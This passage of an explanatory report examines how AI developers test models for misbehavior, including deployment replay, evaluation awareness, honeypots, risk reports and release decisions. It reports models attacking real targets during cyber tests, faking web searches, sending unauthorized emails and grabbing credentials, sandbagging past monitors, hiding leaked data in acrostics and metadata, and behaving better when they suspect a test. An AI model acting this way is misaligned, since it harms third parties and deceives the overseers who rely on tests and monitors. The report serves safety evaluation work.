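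The method's main weakness is that its scenarios are fictional, and a model that notices this, as Astra sometimes did, may act differently than it would in a real situation. An auditing model can also search only for what its instructions suggest or what it thinks to try.

Auditors can also search existing transcripts for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has identified yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI missed. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. An automated audit of simulated conversations later found this "calculator hacking", so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But the behavior was fairly common, and it is the only new one the researchers know of from the period they studied, so this success doesn't tell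 us much about how many rarer problems an audit would miss.

### Replaying real conversations

Those simulated conversations came from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off just after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An auditor searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counts the known kinds. These rates serve as a forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by running the same grading model on real traffic.

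That last step sets replay apart, since a constructed scenario usually has no real-world rate to compare with. OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehavior across several GPT-5 models. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

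For a release decision, it may be more useful to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. When a rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, replay was right 92% of the time, while the hard prompts that OpenAI normally reports in system cards were right 54% of the time, about the same as guessing.

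Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat simply assuming that rates stay the same from one model to the next, but for GPT-5.4 it didn't do so overall. Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. It also forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for that behavior, the model would have passed based on the forecast and then exceeded the limit more than threefold. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay setup and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the product the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

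OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure any behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would see 5,000 cases a day, which might be tolerable for insults or sloppy work but not for sabotage. Old conversations also can't include the new requests people will make once they have a stronger model. The study left out business customers, files attached by users, and everything after the first new reply.

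Coding agents are harder to replay because each step depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI also can't run an unreleased model on its live systems, since the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. It therefore has a second model simulate the systems' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past responses. In an early test, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

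OpenAI used this version to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor classed misbehavior as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. It flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The imitation was less convincing this time, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of cases.

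Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, provides part of the benefit. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to base a release decision on.

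### Monitoring staff use

Once a model is in internal use, the developer can watch it do real work, without having to simulate files, colleagues or consequences. If the model concludes during this work that it is being tested, it is wrong. OpenAI runs its automated monitors on everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including during training and testing.

Monitoring can also reveal behavior that nobody planned to test for. During internal use, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user in its coding tool communicated with one another. Astra's system card includes no measurement of how strongly they tend to do this.

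But monitoring starts after the model already has access to things it could damage, so it can inform external release but comes too late for the decision to let staff use the model. It also depends on the monitor detecting bad behavior and on the model writing down enough of its reasoning, which Astra does less than its predecessor. Flag rates are also hard to compare across models. If engineers give a new model harder jobs, it may be flagged more often even if it behaves no worse, which is a good reason to also replay identical tasks with both models. OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, so OpenAI treats the coding replay mainly as evidence about internal risk.

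### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways and got very different numbers.

First, the researchers showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It flagged 99% to 100% of ordinary ability and alignment tests, and about 5% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". This measures the model's ability to recognize a test when asked. The researchers also searched the model's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found them in 1% to 27% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76%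 of alignment test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, which is probably the best argument for the method. But two of the measures count only what a model writes, and a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

People mostly worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, but it might also behave worse if it decides that the targets are fake and nobody can get hurt. AISI had to consider this possibility after an accident in July 2026. It had given several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

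The setup was partly to blame. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had misconfigured the challenge so that it had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI had deliberately enabled the internet connection. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and similar ones at AI companies shared a lack of monitoring. These faults don't excuse what the models did, since people will also give them badly configured tasks in ordinary use.

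AISI later replayed the incident and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

This experiment is unusually useful because it tests the innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was fake. If that were true, the warning should have reduced the attacks. The explanation is now less likely but still possible, since a model may not believe what a tester tells it about the target. But a developer can no longer dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model suspected it was in one. The replay also supports the earlier point that a model's own statements are weak evidence of what it will do.

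Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay and more often said they were in a test. These two rates alone can't show whether the models became more restrained or better at noticing when restraint is expected.

### What a clean result can prove

Even without evaluation awareness, a test with no failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

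p ≈ 3/n.

If a behavior never appears in n test runs, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true rate, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A tester would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, by giving them misleading hints, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00% across 151 tasks. That figure is more precise than 151 tasks can support, since the true rate could be about 2%. Similar uncertainty remains when a test finds a few failures. AISI found 2 attacks in 500 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

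The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the situations people care about. Propensity tests often break these assumptions. If a tester repeats 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model's behavior depends mainly on the scenario, the 3,000 runs amount to something closer to 30 observations, and the bound for a new scenario would be near 10%. If the model knew it was being tested, even three million clean runs would provide almost no evidence about what it does elsewhere.

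### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

The 3/n bound applies to the rate of misbehavior. A developer may be more interested in whether the model is strategically deceptive, meaning that it would behave well in tests in order to misbehave later. The developer can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is.

Take some invented numbers. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is strategically deceptive. A deceptive model would pass the test 90% of the time, because it usually recognizes what testers want. Any other model would pass 99% of the time, failing occasionally through carelessness. Now imagine 10,000 models like this one:

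| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not deceptive | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,855 | 145 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,855 models that pass, 450 are deceptive, or about 4.6%, so a pass barely lowers the developer's estimate from 5%. Of the 145 that fail, 50 are deceptive, or about 34%. A failure is much more informative, although a model that fails is still more likely to be careless than deceptive.

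A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because both kinds of model usually pass, while the deceptive kind fails ten times as often. If a deceptive model passed only half the time, a pass would lower the probability of deception to 2.6%. If the test scenarios were so tempting that ordinary, well-meaning models failed 5% of the time instead of 1%, a failure would raise it only to about 10%. The starting estimate also matters. With the original pass rates, someone who starts at 20% ends up at 18.5% after a pass and 71% after a failure.

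If deceptive models are so careful that they pass 99.9% of the time, more often than honest but clumsy ones, a pass raises the probability that the model is deceptive. With these numbers, the increase is only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes would lower the developer's estimate from 5% to about 2%. But a deceptive model that can recognize one honeypot can probably recognize the next nine, so the later passes would add little evidence. Better tests would help more than extra ones, especially tests that a deceptive model would probably fail.

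### GPT-6 Astra and the honeypot

OpenAI's honeypot test, the very hard hacking exercise with a second copy of the answer planted nearby, shows how much can depend on this. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the planted copy in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI has also given the figure as 56%). In a September rerun with slightly updated tests, Sol tried in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. Astra did not try in either version. It solved 1.3% of the exercises honestly.

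That is enough to rule out chance as the explanation. If Astra attacked as often as Sol, it would complete even ten independent runs without an attack only about 3 times in 10,000. Something about the model changed, and the disagreement is over what it was.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI says that it created the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and did not build training environments to target it. Training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI believes that what Astra learned there generalized to the unfamiliar test. It also cites improvements elsewhere, such as half as many serious flags in replayed coding work. Six days after the release, OpenAI warned against reading too much into the zero result.

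Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the later GPT-6.2 models, thinks the zero is a bad sign. Earlier models broke rules even where someone was certain to notice, which at least let people see the problem. Because the rate suddenly fell to zero in this kind of test, he suspects Astra has learned to recognize such situations. He would have welcomed a reduction of 50% to 75%, in line with the other results, but finds "almost never" alarming. He does accept that Astra is much better behaved than Sol for everyday purposes.

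Astra's awareness rates give his argument some support. In the replayed coding tasks, its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at its maximum setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not measure a comparable rate for Sol. Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness and short testing time, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

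None of those figures comes from the honeypot test, where the evidence fits Mowshowitz's view less well. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the exercise was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, and attacked it anyway. Mowshowitz answers that Astra had the same suspicions but kept them out of its written reasoning. That could be true, since Astra controls what it writes better than Sol does. But then both voiced suspicion and silence count as evidence for his view, and it is hard to say what Astra could have done in this test that would count against it.

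In the coding replay, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that voiced suspicion explains the improvement, but unvoiced suspicion still could.

AISI's attack simulations fit neither account very well. Astra attacked outside targets too often for a model that had learned a general respect for boundaries. It also often suspected a simulation, so if it were mainly careful to look good in front of testers, it should have attacked less often. Astra may instead have learned to avoid certain recognizable shortcuts and obey explicit limits, while remaining unreliable when the limits are vague. The steep drop in attacks under clearer instructions fits this explanation. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's training removed particular misbehaviors without changing whatever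 produced them, which would produce much the same results.

All three explanations predict a clean honeypot result, so repeating that test would not help to choose between them. They differ about other tests:

| Explanation | Honeypot as OpenAI ran it | Same shortcut, signs of a test removed | Unfamiliar shortcut, vague limits, signs of a test removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra respects boundaries in general | No attacks | Few or none | Few or none |
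| Astra avoids misbehavior that it expects testers to catch | No attacks | More attacks | More attacks |
| Astra has learned to avoid this kind of shortcut | No attacks | Few or none | More attacks |

A tester could investigate the middle column by hiding honeypots inside replayed staff tasks, after checking that a separate model cannot pick them out. The design of *Propensity Inference* would also work well. The tester would independently vary whether the target seems real, whether anyone seems likely to review the model's actions, and how clearly the instructions forbid the shortcut. If attacks rose only when review seemed unlikely, that would be strong evidence for Mowshowitz's reading. If they depended on the wording of the instructions and hardly at all on apparent oversight, OpenAI's problem would be a more ordinary one.

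These experiments still infer the model's suspicions from what it does and writes. Monitoring its internal activations, the patterns of activity inside the network, might reveal a suspicion that it never puts into words. OpenAI is investigating this as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning. When Astra came out, AISI was running follow-up experiments to find out how far the model's belief that it was in a simulation explained its attacks.

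## How do system cards and risk reports use propensity findings?

AISI had not finished those experiments when OpenAI released Astra. Developers often have to judge a model's overall risk while such questions are still open, and they publish their conclusions in system cards and risk reports. In recent documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, propensity findings rarely have to meet a published pass mark. Most inform a written judgment, and readers usually can't tell what result would have changed it.

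### Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report

Anthropic wrote its first full argument about misalignment risk as an exercise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that the company had already deployed by the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was below the AI research capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy then required such an argument, so no release depended on the report, and Anthropic (2025) described it as "not currently load-bearing".

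The report is about sabotage, which Bowman and colleagues use as a broad term for misaligned behavior that becomes a distinct danger in very capable models. The term excludes hallucination, for example. They did not call the report a "safety case" because a safety case would argue that the risk is below a level chosen in advance, and they set no such level. They only tried to describe how much risk there was.

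Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report relies on two general claims about Opus 4. The propensity claim is that the model does not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and the ability claim is that it can't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed. Anthropic was "moderately confident" in both and found them reassuring but not sufficient. The report therefore also goes through the most plausible pathways to sabotage one at a time, taking into account the formal and informal safeguards that limit what the model can do.

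The two claims are not fully independent. Limited ability reduces the damage a model could do, but it also makes the propensity evidence more believable, because a model that is bad at hiding its aims would probably have revealed them in testing. If Opus 4 were much better at concealment than Anthropic thought, both claims would be weaker.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the report over several rounds of revision, and both saw evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Both endorsed the stated level of risk, but METR disputed parts of the argument and evidence behind it. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

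A reviewer's doubts about parts of the argument matter less when the model is fairly weak, because there is plenty of room for error, but the same doubts could change the conclusion for a much stronger model. The exercise led Anthropic to revise its ideas of how sabotage might happen and to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### How later reports changed the argument

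By February 2026, Anthropic was making the argument for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model begins with three claims. The first is about what to expect before testing, given earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. The second is that the alignment tests found no coherent dangerous goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The propensity evidence therefore depends partly on the model's limited ability.

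The tests and internal use did turn up bad behavior. Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorized emails to complete a task and aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use, according to NDTV. Anthropic considered the model overeager at times but still rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Readers can follow that reasoning, but they can't tell from it how many tokens the model would have had to acquire to change the rating.

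In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reorganized the argument into eight claims:

| Possible problem | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low expected harm |
| Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that affects a model's behavior generally | Very unlikely |
| Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that appears only in some contexts | Low expected harm |
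| Known or context-dependent misalignment heads toward catastrophe | Safeguards likely to prevent it |
| Unknown general misalignment heads toward catastrophe | Safeguards somewhat likely to prevent it |
| The analysis overlooks an important threat | Threat modeling sufficient |
| Somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned | Low risk |

Under this structure, a failure adds to the known misalignment, while a clean result supports the claim that there is no undiscovered severe general misalignment. The alignment assessment was one of the main claims in February, but by August it was one of four supports for a single claim.

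The other three supports are experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of the models' actual training. From each support alone, Anthropic concludes that unknown general misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all of them together that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the supports can fail separately, and to some extent they can. For example, the analysis of training doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes tests. But much of Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came from similar tests, so evaluation awareness could weaken both that support and the latest assessment.

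Propensity evidence matters most for this claim because the safeguards are weakest there. Anthropic thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model is broadly misaligned and nobody knows it, so its confidence depends heavily on such a model being very improbable. Anthropic admits that it may underestimate how common evaluation awareness is and how well its models can act covertly, and that abilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow. It also published Claude's review of the assessment, but that review is hard to count as independent.

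### Why the best-aligned model could be the riskiest

A model that behaves better can still pose more risk, as Anthropic said of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model, which came after Opus 4.6, as its most capable frontier model to date, with strikingly higher benchmark scores. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic as calling it the "best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought it probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released.

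The two statements are compatible because Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more harm when it did. For example, a model that misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time causes 1.5 times as much harm overall.

In a separate risk report, Anthropic gave two reasons to think the potential harm had grown. Mythos Preview was much more capable than any earlier model, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity, which also made it better at getting around restrictions. People also used it more autonomously, so it had more opportunities to go wrong with nobody watching. It also still sometimes took worrying actions to get past obstacles in its tasks, as Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 do.

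Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think these errors created significant risk at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would probably have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

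A threshold on propensity alone would have worked badly for Mythos Preview. The model behaved better than earlier models, so it would have passed any limit that they had passed. Anthropic's risk report at least combined the model's conduct with its abilities and uses, but it expressed the result in words that are hard to compare across models.

The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card first gave the alignment risk as "low". On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed section. By August, the incidents during cyber tests had led Anthropic to raise the rating to "low". In the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty. The rating therefore changed because of behavior that nobody had set out to provoke, and no results from planned propensity tests had changed it before.

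Anthropic also rates some models by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated very low in alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This approach avoids a lot of repeated argument. But a developer that only looks for new problems might overlook a known problem that gets slightly worse with each model.

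### What the Claude Mythos 5.2 card leaves open

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Access therefore differs because of what people might do with the model's abilities. The model's own tendencies can't explain the difference, since both versions come from the same model.

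Anthropic kept the misalignment risk at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that the company's risk judgments are based on "vibes". By his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat stronger, and then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions. He wanted to know what higher score on biology would have crossed the threshold, and one could ask the same about alignment.

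The card's most striking propensity finding concerns evaluation awareness. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity look at each transcript from its automated audits, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

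An advantage of this method is that it can detect suspicions a model never writes down. It also makes the result more worrying, because on a plain reading the model's awareness of being tested influenced its behavior in more than two-fifths of the audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card's wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common this awareness is. The paper's bigger criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior.

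Without that estimate, the 43% is hard to interpret. If the affected choices were minor, such as how to word a reply, the audit results might still be a good guide to ordinary use. If awareness often stopped the model from misbehaving, the audit would make it look much safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness lowers its confidence in the model's safety, but a reader can't tell by how much. The card also attaches no release condition to the 43%.

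### GPT-6 Astra behaves better but is harder to monitor

OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but less monitorable, and had to weigh one finding against the other. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement for launch day, includes both findings.

Much of the evidence for better alignment comes from tests in which Astra runs into a barrier. In one set of simulated workplace tasks, the model gets an error such as "access denied" and should respect it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In the replay of staff coding work, serious misalignment flags roughly halved and milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

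OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model do a task and asking a second model, the monitor, what the first one did. The monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning alone, and generally also when the monitor saw everything, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes none. The reasoning it does write can also be euphemistic. In one coding test, Astra often described a workaround that broke the rules as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

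Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the confidential figures that both models leaked as part of a hidden task. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments.

Astra also has much more control over what its reasoning reveals than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote in its reasoning about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

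Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The time horizon measures the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, and AISI did not test whether the model actually evades monitors.

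OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol followed the instruction and dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, given the whole record, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

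These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide, but one test also shows something about its propensity. OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted systems from its honeypot test and added only that a monitor would be reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during coding work, a monitor with the full record always detected it.

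### Can better alignment make up for worse monitoring?

OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra, despite the fall in monitorability, because the model complied with restrictions more consistently. OpenAI regards alignment as the main defense against a misaligned model and monitoring as an additional layer.

This argument is somewhat circular, because OpenAI's evidence of better alignment depends partly on monitoring. In the replayed coding work, OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, the monitor could flag it less often even if its behavior hasn't improved. But for this to explain the whole change, the monitor would have to miss about 53% of the serious cases from Astra that it would have caught from Sol. Serious cases include deleting data and disabling monitoring systems, which usually leave traces outside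 the written reasoning.

Tests that count outcomes are less vulnerable to this problem. OpenAI placed the models in simulated workplaces and looked for results such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The rate of bad outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With the default instructions for customers' agents, which say when to ask for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. So Astra probably behaves better than Sol, but the improvement in ordinary use is smaller than the most favorable comparison suggests.

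Transformer, a publication that covers AI, was more concerned about the combination of findings. A model that notices when it is being tested, controls its reasoning and needs little reasoning to solve problems could tell its graders what they want to hear while doing something else. OpenAI was relying on low rates of misbehavior as evidence of alignment, although Apollo Research, one of its outside testers, had already declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence.

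The sandbagging result also affects Astra's capability ratings. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement, partly because it solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the indicative mark for High. This conclusion assumes that Astra was trying. Nothing suggests that it wasn't, and Astra did not covertly hold back its reasoning when OpenAI asked it to underperform and merely mentioned a monitor. But OpenAI's tests show that its monitors might not have noticed if Astra had held back. A capability rating can therefore depend on a judgment about propensity, even if the threshold does not mention propensity.

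### What OpenAI attached to the findings

Some of Astra's propensity results had consequences and others only appear in the card:

| Evidence about Astra | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Alignment tests before staff use | Astra had to pass before internal deployment, which began with restricted use |
| Risk that Astra attacks something on its own initiative | Misalignment monitoring of tool use by customers' agents |
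| Fall in monitorability | A promise not to accept further decline beyond an unpublished limit |
| 60 attacks in 499 AISI runs | More experiments by AISI, but no stated release condition |
| Apollo's low misbehavior rates and high test awareness | A caveat about how much the low rates prove |

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is the clearest link between a capability threshold and propensity. Because Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed safeguards against harmful actions that no authorized user had requested, as well as against misuse. It therefore extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model. The monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem.

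This safeguard has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI does not apply it to one older programming interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, the safeguard can send an alert but can't link them into a full record or pause the conversation automatically. It also relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which the model has become better at controlling.

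OpenAI's promise about monitorability comes closest to a rule for future models. The company wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. But it did not publish the limit, and under the exception, stronger alignment evidence could justify a further decline. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release based on an internal report more detailed than the public card.

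### Google DeepMind reports on ability instead

Google DeepMind's documents devote less space to propensity. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk: weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It addresses misalignment under a separate "exploratory approach" based on situational awareness and stealth.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts misalignment and machine learning research in the same section. It has a "tracked" capability level for stealth and situational awareness, and "critical" capability levels for machine learning research. This gives misalignment a more regular place in the framework, but the tracked level still concerns what a model can do.

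### Can outside assessors affect a release?

Outside testers produced some of the most important findings about Astra, including the supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, but they had little time. Apollo tested Astra in six simulated environments over three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. AISI could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent. During AISI's work, summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long simulated cyber runs. Testers with such limited time and access can warn a developer about a problem, but can't offer much assurance that there are no others.

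Both companies have since given some assessors longer-term access. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but unlike the regulators that employ bank examiners, METR is a nonprofit with no authority to order a company to change its practices.

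In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo, the AI research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Even a short delay could matter, since a critical report has less influence once customers are using the model.

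Executives at both companies still make the release decisions, so assessors can influence those decisions only through evidence, persuasion and publicity. Assessors may be most useful before a decision, when embedded staff can check the claims in a draft risk report against records the public never sees. METR did this for the pilot sabotage report, but its doubts did not change the stated level of risk.

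A more recent case concerns ability. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so METR's estimates fall on both sides of it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold and released the model. Mowshowitz objected, but neither he nor METR could overrule the judgment.

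## When have propensity findings changed a release?

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October 2026 but dropped because it was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its permissions than its predecessor. In other cases, developers have usually responded to a bad finding by retraining the model or monitoring it more closely. Some of their biggest decisions followed an alarming incident and a capability result that came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

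### GPT-4o: a rollback and a promise

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behavior was much milder than sabotage, but it was a tendency rather than a gap in the model's abilities, and it affected a product with hundreds of millions of users.

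OpenAI recognized the problem only after external release, despite an earlier warning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the post-mortem it published a week after the update, reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because many people enjoy flattery.

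OpenAI had no rule for weighing the testers' unease against the quantitative results. Its Preparedness Framework covered severe harm, and its published description of how models should behave discouraged sycophancy but did not make avoiding it a condition of launch.

OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. It needed no new evidence because people had already been using that version. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as "blocking concerns" in future safety reviews, even if it could judge them only from rough measures or testers' impressions. A qualitative warning could now outweigh good test scores, though OpenAI set no limit on how much deception was too much.

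### Claude Opus 4: advice against an early version

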